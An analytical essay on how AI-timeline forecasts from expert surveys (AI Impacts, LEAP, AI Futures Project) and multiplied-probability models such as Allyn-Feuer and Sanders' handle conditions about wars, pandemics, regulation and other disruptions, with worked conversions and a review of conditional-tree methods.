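According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions in that round were identical to those in the earlier two, so the move from 2060 to 2047 doesn't come from a change in the clause. Nor would a change in how much respondents worried about war have moved their dates, if they followed the instruction. The dates in the first two rows are harder to compare because the milestone and the kind of respondent changed along with the clause.

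AI Impacts also told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". For narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, it defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not the laboratory would choose to. A ban on using a finished system would not change such a forecast, but a ban on the research needed to build the system would, unless the respondent treated the ban as a disruption and left it out.

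### Respondents who answered "never"

Müller and Bostrom also let people tick a box marked "never" instead of choosing a year. Only 2 people ticked it for a 10% chance and 7 for a 50% chance, but 28 did for a 90% chance. Müller and Bostrom had told them to ignore disruptions, so these 28 presumably doubted that AI of this kind was possible, or that anyone would ever build it.

The researchers left the "never" answers out of their averages, so the 2075 figure is the median among the 142 people who gave a year for 90%. If the other 28 are counted as later than any date, only about 42% of respondents gave 2075 or earlier, and the median for the whole group is later than 2075. Leaving out the "never" answers has little effect on the 2040 date because so few people chose "never" for 50%.

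A reader who wants an unconditional forecast therefore has to adjust for the wars and other disruptions that the clause excluded, and for the respondents whose answers the researchers set aside. The second adjustment would be necessary even if nobody expected a disruption.

### Sixty-nine years between tasks and occupations

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked 1,714 people when machines would be able to do every task, and 774 when machines would be able to do every occupation. Respondents gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, though the two dates should be close because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, when the dates for occupations were 2136 and 2164.

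Only the question about tasks included the instruction to assume no major disruption. Grace and colleagues list this as one possible reason for the gap. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) were more explicit in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, where they wrote that the difference could conceivably come from "respondents expecting major disruption to scientific progress".

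Other figures from the survey suggest that the clause explains little of the gap. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the data and lists more points on the original curves. The average probability for tasks reaches 20% in 2031, but for occupations it is only 10% in 2037. If the clause were the only reason for this difference, respondents would have to believe that disruptions will prevent or delay more than half of the arrivals that would otherwise happen by 2037. It's hard to believe that the average AI researcher held that view, though some people may.

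The raw answers, before any curve-fitting, show a similar gap. People who were asked for probabilities gave an average of 55% for all tasks within 40 years, but 25% for all occupations within 50 years. To explain this gap, disruptions would again have to prevent more than half of the arrivals.

The order of the questions is a more likely explanation. Before the question about all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. People who have just thought about a job that is hard to automate may well give a later date for all occupations. The preprint suggests instead that respondents may have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work, or that they may have answered about when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction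 not to.

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of two question wordings, which allows a cleaner comparison. Half gave the year by which a milestone would reach a stated probability, and half gave its probability by a stated year. For all tasks, the 50% date was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. The researchers don't know which format is more accurate. Both groups had the same milestone and the same assumption about disruptions, so wording alone can double the forecast time to AI.

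AI Impacts would have to ask two random groups the question about tasks, one with the clause and one without it, to measure the clause's effect in the same way. Its surveys gave the clause to everyone who answered that question, so they can't show whether it changed people's answers or whether most people leave war out of an AI forecast anyway, as some commenters on Garrabrant's post suspected.

One result in the 2023 survey hints that respondents were picturing undisturbed progress. They estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they joined it. Extending that rate of progress gives a median of 19 more years. This calculation doesn't account for wars or depressions, and its result is fairly close to the 24 years that people gave when asked about all tasks directly. But the extrapolation also ignores any acceleration and concerns separate areas of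 AI, so the match may be a coincidence.

### How the clause gets lost

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to ignore disruptions but left this condition out of their paper's summary, which gives a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. Grace and colleagues kept a short version in their summary, "if science continues undisrupted", but many people who cite their result omit it.

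*VentureBeat*, a technology news site, left out the clause in its headline, *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks in 20 years*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, also omits it when giving the 2047 date. The review describes the milestone in words from Müller and Bostrom's survey, as AI that can do most professions as well as a typical person, but the people who gave the 2047 date were asked about a much more demanding milestone.

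The date for all tasks, which assumes undisturbed science, is also the one that people repeat. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 works that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results. Of the seven that gave a date for all tasks or all occupations, six gave only the date for tasks and one gave both. The sample is small, but it suggests that most readers see the date for tasks and never see the much later date for occupations, which was forecast without that assumption.

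Allwork.Space's *AI experts predict 50% chance that AI will automate all human jobs* (2024) is an exception. The article, from a site about the future of work, put the 2116 date in its headline and quoted the full sentence, including the clause.

Adamczewski proposed combining the two questions into a single result, arguing that they are two ways of asking the same thing. Weighting them equally and using the median respondent instead of the average gives a 50% date of 2073. A single figure would stop people from choosing whichever date suits them. But half of the answers behind it assume no disruption and half don't, so it is neither a stable-world forecast nor an unconditional one. Adamczewski mentions this difference in a footnote but leaves it out of the one-sentence summary recommended for general use, which gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

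How much the omission misleads a reader depends on the risk of disruption. Suppose that, without disruptions, AI has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, 24 years after the survey. If the risk of an event that permanently ends AI development is 1% a year, the unconditional probability of AI by 2047 is about 45%, and if the risk is 2% a year, it is about 41%. The error is smaller if most disruptions only cause delays. Either way, it is smaller than the effect of asking for probabilities instead of years.

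A missing condition can also be harmless. In the headline of Croxton's (2026) news article *‘I was seriously wrong’*, experts say that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". A chance of war would not make that statement false, because it claims only that early arrival is possible. The condition matters once a writer attaches a probability to the date.

### LEAP's forecast in two parts

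The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and surveys, asks two questions instead of including a clause about disruptions. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, people in the AI industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from the panel's eighth wave, held from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

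Panelists first gave the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expect this to happen, if it does. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions.

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
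- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% probability that a majority will agree before 2100. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% probability by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The heading above these results gives 2050 as the experts' median forecast for AGI, but that median covers only the futures in which AGI arrives this century, which together have a probability of 80%. Multiplying each probability in the results by 80% gives a rough forecast that counts every future. The chance of AGI by 2050 is then about 40%, not the 50% a reader would infer from the heading alone.

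| Date | Given that AGI arrives before 2100 | Counting every future |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| By 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional median is the date when the middle column reaches 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. 62.5% is halfway between the column's figures for 2050 and 2065, so the median is about 2057, seven years later than the date in the heading. For superforecasters, the chance by 2047 is about 40%.

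These conversions are approximate because the product of two medians isn't necessarily the median of the products. For example, three panelists might give AGI a 100%, 80% and 40% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does arrive before 2100, they might put the chance that it comes by 2050 at 50%, 80% and 30% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each panelist's two answers gives unconditional forecasts for 2050 of 50%, 64% and 12%, with a median of 50%. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each panelist's answers before taking the median.

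### What the missing 20% contains

LEAP's two questions don't separate disruptions from other reasons AGI might not arrive. The 20% chance that no majority agrees by 2100 could include a nuclear war, a permanent ban, an unsolved technical problem, and a long argument among panelists about whether a system meets the definition. A panelist who thinks AGI is very hard and one who expects a catastrophe could both answer 80%.

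Even so, the answers give some idea of the size of the effect. For a forecaster who holds exactly these beliefs and thinks disruptions would be permanent and unrelated to AI progress, the stable-world median can't be later than about 2057, because the stable-world probability is never below the unconditional one. It also can't be earlier than 2050, because looking only at futures in which AGI arrives favours early dates, as it did for Alice. So even if the whole 20% were due to wars and pandemics, ignoring them would bring the median forward by seven years at most. The stable-world median could be earlier than 2050 if disruptions are more likely when AI is advancing quickly, or if they delay AGI rather than prevent it.

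The eighth wave also included a question about what will enable or block AGI by 2040. The answers could show how many panelists are thinking about war or regulation and how many about technical limits. The institute's summary of the wave mentions the question but not the results.

### A vote share reported as a probability

Another LEAP question caused a dispute over what its answers meant. In the first wave, in summer 2025, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. Panelists then estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched what had happened.

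The institute first reported the results as probabilities, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. If an election forecaster expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may be 80% or 90%. Similarly, a panelist who expects 30% of the panel to choose the slow scenario will answer 30%, whether they are almost certain of that share or only slightly favour it.

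Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, defended the use of probabilities, arguing that researchers can score forecasts of what the panel will later say and pointing to earlier research on resolving questions this way. But Murphy agreed that the report should say "best matching". The institute later went further and, as Bouchard noted on 2 December 2025, reworded the result to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It also changed *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel. The old wording had already spread, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025), in a December blog post about the panel, described the figure as a 23% chance.

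A vote share can equal a probability in one special case, when everyone will agree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Each scenario's share will then be either 0% or 100%, so a panelist who gives rapid progress a 23% chance will expect it to receive an average share of 23%. When the outcome is unclear and the panel splits, the vote share and the probability can differ.

Disruptions are usually not the most likely outcome, so a forecaster who pictures only the most likely future will leave them out. Suppose a panelist sees a 20% chance that a war stops AI progress before 2030, in which case all panelists would choose the slow scenario. If there is no war, the panelist expects 15% to choose it. Weighting the two cases by their probability gives 32%. But when asked "what percent of panelists will choose slow progress?", the panelist may picture only the future without a war and answer 15%.

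The three scenarios also have no separate category for disruption. Bouchard complained that even the slow scenario requires a lot of progress, including AI that can do about half of freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. Murphy replied that the slow scenario also covers anything slower, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached it. On that reading, "slow" includes both a war that stopped AI progress in 2027 and ordinary modest progress, and the 28% figure doesn't show how much weight experts put on either.

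LEAP's later question about AGI also depends on what panelists will say, but it asks for the probability that more than half of them will agree, so the answer is a probability rather than a vote share.

An analyst needs a probability of catastrophe to turn a stable-world forecast into an unconditional one, and such probabilities may be even more sensitive to wording than AI dates. Bouchard cites a 2023 study in which the same institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Murphy thought this showed how hard it is to measure very low probabilities and shouldn't be taken as typical of survey questions. Few AI questions involve such small numbers, but a question about extinction-level events does.

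### Forecasters who had assumed different things

People who forecast AI for a living can also be unclear about what they assume. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had not made clear whether they were forecasting when AI milestones would actually appear or when they would appear if nothing, such as government intervention, slowed progress down.

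The group's supplementary materials had implied that its forecasts were adjusted for non-technical slowdowns. But its members wrote that in practice they hadn't thought much about the question, and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. They decided to make all their future forecasts conditional on progress going "as fast as is technically feasible", which they considered more informative than trying to estimate how likely various levels of slowdown were.

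This makes the group's earlier forecasts harder to interpret. When two members gave different dates, they may have disagreed about AI, or one may have allowed for regulation while the other didn't. The same doubt applies to the forecast by Kokotajlo that Ord cited, because it predates the clarification. A chart of the group's views over several years may also mix the two kinds of forecast.

The August dates are for an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give it up. The last column of the table shows how much the condition could matter, assuming a constant chance of AI arriving each year and a hazard of 10% a year for a slowdown that lasts beyond the forecaster's 50% date.

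| Forecaster | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by | Chance by the 50% date, allowing for a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 47% |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 45% |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 43% |

Even a fairly high risk of slowdown changes these forecasts by only a few percentage points, because the forecast dates are so near to the present. The three authors' medians are now conditional on the same thing but still differ by more than two years, so most of that disagreement must be about AI.

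It isn't clear whether "as fast as is technically feasible" excludes a war, because the only example given is government intervention. If a war destroyed most of the world's advanced chip factories, developers might still be going as fast as was technically feasible with the chips they had left. Lifland's 90% date is 2070, and the reasons Lifland gives for later dates are possible mistakes in the group's model and a shortage of training data. Halstead mentions possible difficulties with alignment and "unknown unknowns", which could include a war. Neither author names war or pandemic as a reason for later dates.

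The August post still calls the forecasts "all-things-considered", which the group had earlier defined as meaning what will happen in the world. But the same forecasts now assume the fastest feasible progress, so a forecast with that label may leave out some things that could happen. This weakens the label as evidence that the group's November forecast accounts for a war over Taiwan.

### The November forecast and its condition

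In November, Lifland and colleagues worded the condition differently, forecasting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This may be a shorter version of the August condition, but taken literally it excludes fewer scenarios. It allows a minor slowdown, as well as a war or depression that nobody intended as a way of slowing AI.

The change in wording can't explain why the dates moved closer, because allowing for more kinds of delay would either make a forecast later or leave it unchanged. Lifland and colleagues moved their dates mainly because of a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. They inferred that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less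 than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

These forecasts also extend trends as if nothing will interrupt them, whatever conditions the forecasts state. One extends the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line and predicts the superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. Another extends the speed-up that AI company staff report from using AI, and predicts the same milestone in mid-2028. A third uses the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated, and points to late 2027. A forecaster who wants to count wars or export bans has to add them afterwards.

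The same authors gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They didn't repeat the condition about slowdowns there, but presumably meant it to apply.

Even in a one-year forecast, a condition can matter if it excludes something that governments or companies might soon do. Suppose a reader takes "likely" in 2027 to mean 60%, and sees a 15% chance of a pause early and strict enough to prevent the superhuman researcher from arriving that year. The unconditional probability is then 60% times 85%, or 51%. An unrelated war with a 2% chance per year would lower the probability by less than one percentage point over the same period.

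Some pauses have little effect. In December 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay in training its next model would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. A delay that short would not visibly change a forecast measured in years, which may be why the November condition mentions only a "substantial" slowdown.

### Forecasts without a condition

Several of LEAP's forecasts have no stated condition. In the eighth wave, panelists estimated AI's impact on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that it would be comparable to a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would belong in the highest category, alongside the rise of humans. These probabilities should already account for futures in which a war or a ban leaves AI with a smaller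 role by 2040, so reducing them for the risk of war would count that risk twice.

The experts also gave a median date of 2030 for AI to complete software tasks that take a person at least eight hours, with an 80% success rate. Superforecasters gave 2028 and the public 2037. This question also set no condition that a reader would need to adjust for.

The LEAP and AI Futures Project forecasts assume different conditions, but this explains little of the gap between them. LEAP's definition of AGI and the AI Futures Project's forecast of AI that automates all white-collar work describe roughly similar systems. LEAP's experts gave about a 20% chance by 2039, counting every future. The AI Futures Project's lowest figure was 35% before 2028, apparently assuming no deliberate slowdown. To get from 35% to 20% by allowing for disruptions alone, a forecaster would have to believe that something would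 delay AI until after 2039 in at least 43% of the futures where it was on course to arrive before 2028. Most of the gap must therefore come from different views about AI, or from the six months of progress between the two forecasts.

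## Forecasts that multiply in war, pandemic and regulation

A forecaster who starts from technology alone can account for disruptions by multiplying the forecast by the probability of avoiding each one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) made the fullest attempt at this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, and estimated the probability at 0.4%. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, including physical work, so it requires robots as well as software. They expect AGI to arrive much earlier in forms too expensive or too uneven to meet this standard.

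Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders wrote the paper for a 2023 contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. The foundation divided $225,000 among six other entries. Allyn-Feuer was then a director of AI product at the drug company GSK. Sanders worked at OpenAI and had placed well in several forecasting competitions.

| Step | Chance, given the steps above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
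| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AGI costs under $25 an hour, per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Someone invents cheap, good robots and scales them up | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail AI | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
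| War doesn't derail AI | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail AI | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depression doesn't derail AI | 95% | 0.40% |

The first five steps, which are technical, give a forecast of 1.06% for a world with no derailments, just over the limit in the paper's title. The chance of avoiding all five derailments is about 38%. The technical steps divide the probability by about 94 and the derailments divide it by a further 2.7, so the headline forecast depends mostly on technology.

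The derailment figures matter far more to someone who disagrees with the technical ones. They lower Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast by less than one percentage point, but a forecaster who accepted them and started from a stable-world probability of 60% would end up at 23%.

### Where the derailment figures come from

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 40% chance that a severe war breaks out by 2042 if the world is otherwise on course for transformative AGI. They give such a war a 75% chance of causing enough delay to matter, so they put the risk of derailment by war at 30%. Their main example is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, because TSMC made all of the most advanced AI chips at the time of writing.

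They don't think losing TSMC would make AGI impossible. In the online discussion of the paper, Sanders listed what would have to happen before supply recovered. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, would have to bid for space at Samsung's factories, and Samsung would have to get out of existing contracts. Engineers would then have to adapt the chip designs to Samsung's equipment, make new masks (the stencils for printing circuits) and fix the early manufacturing faults. Companies would also need to build new factories without knowing whether the conflict would spread. Sanders expected all this to take a handful of years.

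The 90% for pandemics is the product of two 95% chances of escape. The authors expect a world on course for transformative AGI to face a lower risk from natural pandemics than today's world, and a higher risk from engineered ones.

They assume about a 0.5% chance of a severe depression each year, or 10% over twenty years, and expect half of such depressions to cause a derailment. One critic thought one in ten was more realistic, since research papers, patents and the size of AI models had all kept growing through past financial crises. Using that figure would raise the final forecast only from 0.40% to 0.42%.

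In the paper, regulation and war are each a 30% risk. Another critic had no firm objection to the number for regulation but would usually leave it out, to tell people what will happen if nobody acts. Without the regulation risk, the forecast is 0.57%, the version a government would need when deciding whether to regulate.

### When the derailments are supposed to happen

The second critic also thought the paper was inconsistent about whether derailments come before or after AGI. It often discussed them as though AGI already existed, for instance when considering how AI might help someone engineer a pandemic, but it multiplied the risks as though they came before transformative AGI. If all five technical steps have already happened, there is nothing left to derail. Anyone who gives those steps a 1% chance of happening by 2043 should also expect that, if they do happen by then, it will be just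 before the deadline, which leaves little time for a war afterwards.

Sanders replied that the first five numbers give the chance of transformative AGI assuming no derailments, and the other five give the chance of avoiding a derailment when AI is otherwise on course. A war in 2025 can therefore count as a derailment even though most of the technical steps would have come later. Risks that depend on advanced AI can count too, because Sanders expects ordinary AGI to exist for quite some time before transformative AGI.

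On this reading the multiplication is valid, because it counts only disruptions that come early enough to stop AI from arriving, as the competing-risks formulas require. But each estimate then has to cover the right years. The combined risk from regulation and AI-caused delay is 37%. Suppose that figure is for a risk that builds up steadily over twenty years, but the risk applies only in the last five, once AI is powerful. The combined risk would then be about 11%, and the final answer would be 0.57% instead of 0.40%.

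The reply also reverses the argument about late arrival, because a later date gives derailments more time to happen. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that transformative AGI would arrive late in their twenty-year window, and they advise readers who expect it within five or ten years to use lower derailment risks. A 62% risk over twenty years equals a constant hazard of about 4.9% a year. At that rate, a forecaster who is 60% confident in the technology would get the following figures.

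| Years until AI is due | Chance that a derailment comes first | Forecast after derailments |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 47% |
| 10 | 39% | 37% |
| 20 | 62% | 23% |

Even these figures are probably too pessimistic for someone who expects AI soon. If AI has only a 1% chance of being on course to arrive by 2043, most of the on-course futures will only just meet that deadline, and a two-year chip shortage would make them miss it. For a forecaster who expects AI in 2030, the same shortage would move its arrival to 2032, still eleven years before the deadline. A forecaster with an earlier median therefore shouldn't reuse the 75% chance that a war would delay AI past 2043.

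The paper's own 41% forecast for 2100 fits this pattern. If that figure is the product of the same ten steps' probabilities, the chance of avoiding every derailment by 2100 must be at least 41%, compared with 38% by 2043. The period is almost four times as long, but a delay of a few years is much less likely to matter.

### Risks that overlap

The fifth step is massive growth in chip production, and the war estimate is supposed to assume that this has happened. Yet the paper's discussion of war focuses on Taiwan, which might be much less important in a world with many more chip factories. Sanders called this a great criticism and accepted that the estimate might be too closely tied to where factories are today. Halving the risk of a derailing war would raise the paper's overall forecast to 0.49%.

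More factories wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, though. Sanders described a 2035 in which Nvidia already buys most of what TSMC and Samsung can make. If TSMC's factories then shut down, Nvidia couldn't switch to Samsung, because Nvidia would already be using most of Samsung's capacity.

Another commenter suspected that the paper counts some risks twice, since the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War were part of one causal chain. They would have put all causes of delay in one category. Sanders thought that the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past century looked fairly independent, and said that the authors had tried to estimate each risk assuming that the others didn't occur.

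If they succeeded, overlap between the risks causes no error, because multiplying probabilities in this way is correct even for linked events. If they failed, the error is largest when the risks overlap completely. The five risks combine to 62% if they are independent, but to only 30% if regulation and war always occur together and the smaller risks occur only in futures that those two would derail anyway. In that case, the paper's answer would be 0.74%, and the forecaster who is 60% confident in the technology would arrive at 42% instead of 23%.

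The technical estimates may already include some disruptions. A critic noticed that the 60% for algorithms draws on evidence about how complicated projects go wrong. Some past projects failed because money ran out or governments changed their priorities. A forecaster who accounts for those failures and then lowers the forecast again for depression and regulation counts the same risks twice. In the extreme case, the five technical estimates already include every disruption, and the unconditional forecast is 1.1%.

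All of these corrections have the same ceiling. However badly the authors overestimated the derailments, removing them can't raise the answer above 1.1%.

### Events that speed AI up

The paper treats every disruption as either lowering the forecast or leaving it unchanged, but some could raise it. One critic proposed adding a chance of being "rerailed", meaning that something extreme puts AI on course when it otherwise wouldn't have been. The critic's examples were an international race like the one to the Moon, an expensive AGI that makes key scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that greatly increases investment.

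The critic gave each of these a 5% chance of putting AI back on course, which makes about a 14% chance that at least one of the three would. Because AI is off course in about 99% of the futures in this model, nearly all of that 14% is added to the forecast, which rises from 0.4% to about 14%. Even a 1% chance for each would raise it to about 3%. Sanders agreed that the paper hadn't set aside probability for such events, and that doing so was "very reasonable" and gives much higher numbers.

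War could also make transformative AGI by 2043 more likely if governments respond by spending heavily on AI. Another commenter gave about a 20% chance that an invasion of Taiwan would have this effect, and a higher chance if it came before 2030. Suppose one in ten of the wars that have this effect speeds up AI enough to meet the deadline. With a 40% chance of war, this would add 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1, or about 0.8 percentage points, which is twice the 0.4% forecast the paper reached without counting this effect.

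There are reasons to use numbers smaller than 5%. If AI is several decades off track, a boom or a race may not be enough, as the critic who suggested them admitted. The forecast may also already include the second event on the list, since Sanders wrote that the technical estimates assume early forms of AGI will rapidly accelerate progress and investment. But the basic objection is sound, and it is a stronger reason to doubt the 0.4% figure than any complaint about the derailments.

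Leaving out surprises that could put AI back on course distorts a forecast much less when the stable-world probability is higher. If that probability is 60%, AI is off course in only 40% of futures. Adding the same 14% chance of getting back on course then raises the forecast, after accounting for derailments, from 23% to 28%. Someone who gives AI a low stable-world probability should therefore spend most of their effort on surprises that could help AI, and someone who gives it a high one should concentrate on those that could stop it.

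### The multiple-stage objection

Many readers objected to the form of the argument more than to any of its numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had earlier described a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone lists the stages that must happen before an outcome, gives each a probability and multiplies them into a tiny number. With enough stages, this method makes almost any outcome look unlikely, including ones that later happen. People also tend to forget that there may be other ways to reach a stage, or a way to skip it.

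A commenter who defended the method pointed out that Yudkowsky had based the supposed fallacy on only two examples. Businesses often multiply the probabilities of successive stages to predict how many people who see a product will buy it, and this works better than guessing the total. But a business can check each stage against thousands of customers, which nobody can do for the invention of AGI.

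Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection. They wrote that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and named the two errors to look for: missing a parallel path, and using unconditional probabilities where the method needs conditional ones. They believed they had avoided both. As evidence, they said their unconditional estimate for chips and power would be much lower than the 46% in the table.

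The second error is serious when the steps have a common cause. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI research is easy. If it is easy, each of the five technical steps has a 90% chance of success, and if it isn't, each has a 30% chance. Each step then has a 36% chance overall, and multiplying the five chances together gives 0.6%. The right answer is 6%, because research was easy in almost all the futures where every step succeeds.

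The correct conditional probabilities in this example are 36%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 84%. They rise because each success is further evidence that research is easy. The paper's technical estimates are 60%, 40%, 16%, 60% and 46%, which show no such rise. The steps may differ in difficulty, so this doesn't prove a mistake, but the 16% looks suspicious because it applies to a world that has already invented the algorithms and made AGIs that learn faster than people. One critic regarded better algorithms, faster learning, cheaper computing and better robots as parts of a single trend.

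Small errors also compound over ten steps. If every estimate in the paper moved halfway to certainty, so that 60% became 80% and 90% became 95%, the answer would rise thirtyfold, from 0.4% to 12%. A person who dislikes giving probabilities close to 100% could easily be wrong by that much. The final figure is therefore much less reliable than any of the ten estimates behind it, and a reader can learn more from those estimates than from their product.

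### The technical estimates in 2026

Progress in software since 2023 makes the first two estimates look low. Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, it had moved to November 2027. An automated coder falls far short of a machine that can do nearly all work, but people who expect an automated coder in 2027 are unlikely to put the chance of having the necessary algorithms by 2043 at only 60%.

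The estimate for learning has more support. Sanders argued that the slow part of learning is collecting data in the real world, training on it and trying again, and gave the example of self-driving cars, which take much longer than a teenager to learn to drive. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* still counted complex real-world tasks as a weakness of AI models. The episode describes experiments in which AI managers run a real café and a real shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It lists the gap between this messy work and well-defined tasks as one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI.

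The cost estimate is furthest from what experts now expect. The first three steps together have a 3.8% chance by 2043. LEAP's experts gave AGI that can do most non-physical work about a 20% chance by 2039, which is four years earlier, and their forecast includes futures with wars and other disruptions. Their definition allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as a human, but that explains little of the difference. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based the cost on an estimate of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second for the human brain. Sanders said that lowering this by a factor of ten to a hundred would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16% chance given to the cost step. Allowing five times the cost should therefore add less than 10 points, which would raise the combined chance of the three steps to about 6% at most.

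Sanders also admitted that he could fairly easily be persuaded to lower the brain estimate somewhat. Adding the full 20 points would raise the paper's final answer to only 0.9%.

Better software doesn't settle the remaining two technical steps. Even if the first three were certain, the estimates for robots and for chips and power would leave a 28% chance, which the derailments would cut to about 10%. A reader who cares only about office work can drop the robot estimate, which leaves 46% before derailments and 17% after. How outdated the paper's forecast is therefore depends a good deal on whether "transformative" has to include physical work such as plumbing and construction.

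Sanders guessed, without much thought, that the chance by 2053 might be 3%. The extra ten years would give developers time to build factories, collect data and "recover from rare setbacks". Sanders defended the reasoning in their most recent forum comments (as of December 2025) but gave no new figure for 2043.

### Conditional trees

A forecast can also account for background events by asking which of them would change it most. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested such a method for the Forecasting Research Institute in *Conditional Trees*. A conditional tree starts from an "ultimate question" and branches into earlier events, with a separate probability for the ultimate question on each branch.

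The ultimate question in their case study was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which they defined as the population falling below 5,000. Between May 2022 and October 2023 they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person estimated the probability of extinction, then named earlier events that they thought were at least 10% likely and would significantly change that estimate. The researchers turned these into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event did or didn't happen.

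The researchers ranked the questions by "value of information", which measures how far a forecaster expects the answer to move their belief. An event scores highly only if it is reasonably likely and important. For example, a forecaster might give AI a 48% chance of arriving by 2040 and a blockade of Taiwan a 20% chance by 2030. With a blockade, the AI forecast would fall to 30%, and without one it would rise to 52.5%. The average shift, weighted by how likely each answer is, is 7.2 percentage points. A nuclear war might cut the forecast from 48% to 5%, but if its chance is only 1%, the average shift is less than 1 point.

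McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from their interviews against 10 of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). For questions about 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

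All the scores were low. On a scale where 100% is the most any question could reveal, the best was 6.3%, for a question about AI causing large-scale deaths and a weak response to them. The next best, at 3.6%, was about whether AI systems would shut many people out of their bank accounts, elections, homes or jobs by 2030. The top question from the websites scored 0.28%. The closest of those ten to a deliberate halt, a question about restrictions on computing power, scored 0.13%. A halt could still matter for AI timelines, because a forecaster could think it would delay AI by a decade without changing their view of extinction by 2100.

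The evidence is also thin because only eight people supplied the scores, and they made difficult forecasts about unlikely events very quickly. The experts favoured questions about whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI with human aims, while the superforecasters preferred ones about concrete harms. The study can't show whether expertise or prior opinion explains this difference, because the experts were all highly concerned about AI and the superforecasters were relatively sceptical. The method also took a lot of work, and the researchers suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future.

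Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened part of the exercise to the public. Visitors to the forecasting website can answer the ultimate question and four of the most informative earlier ones, then say how each answer would change their forecast of extinction.

### Obstacles and branches

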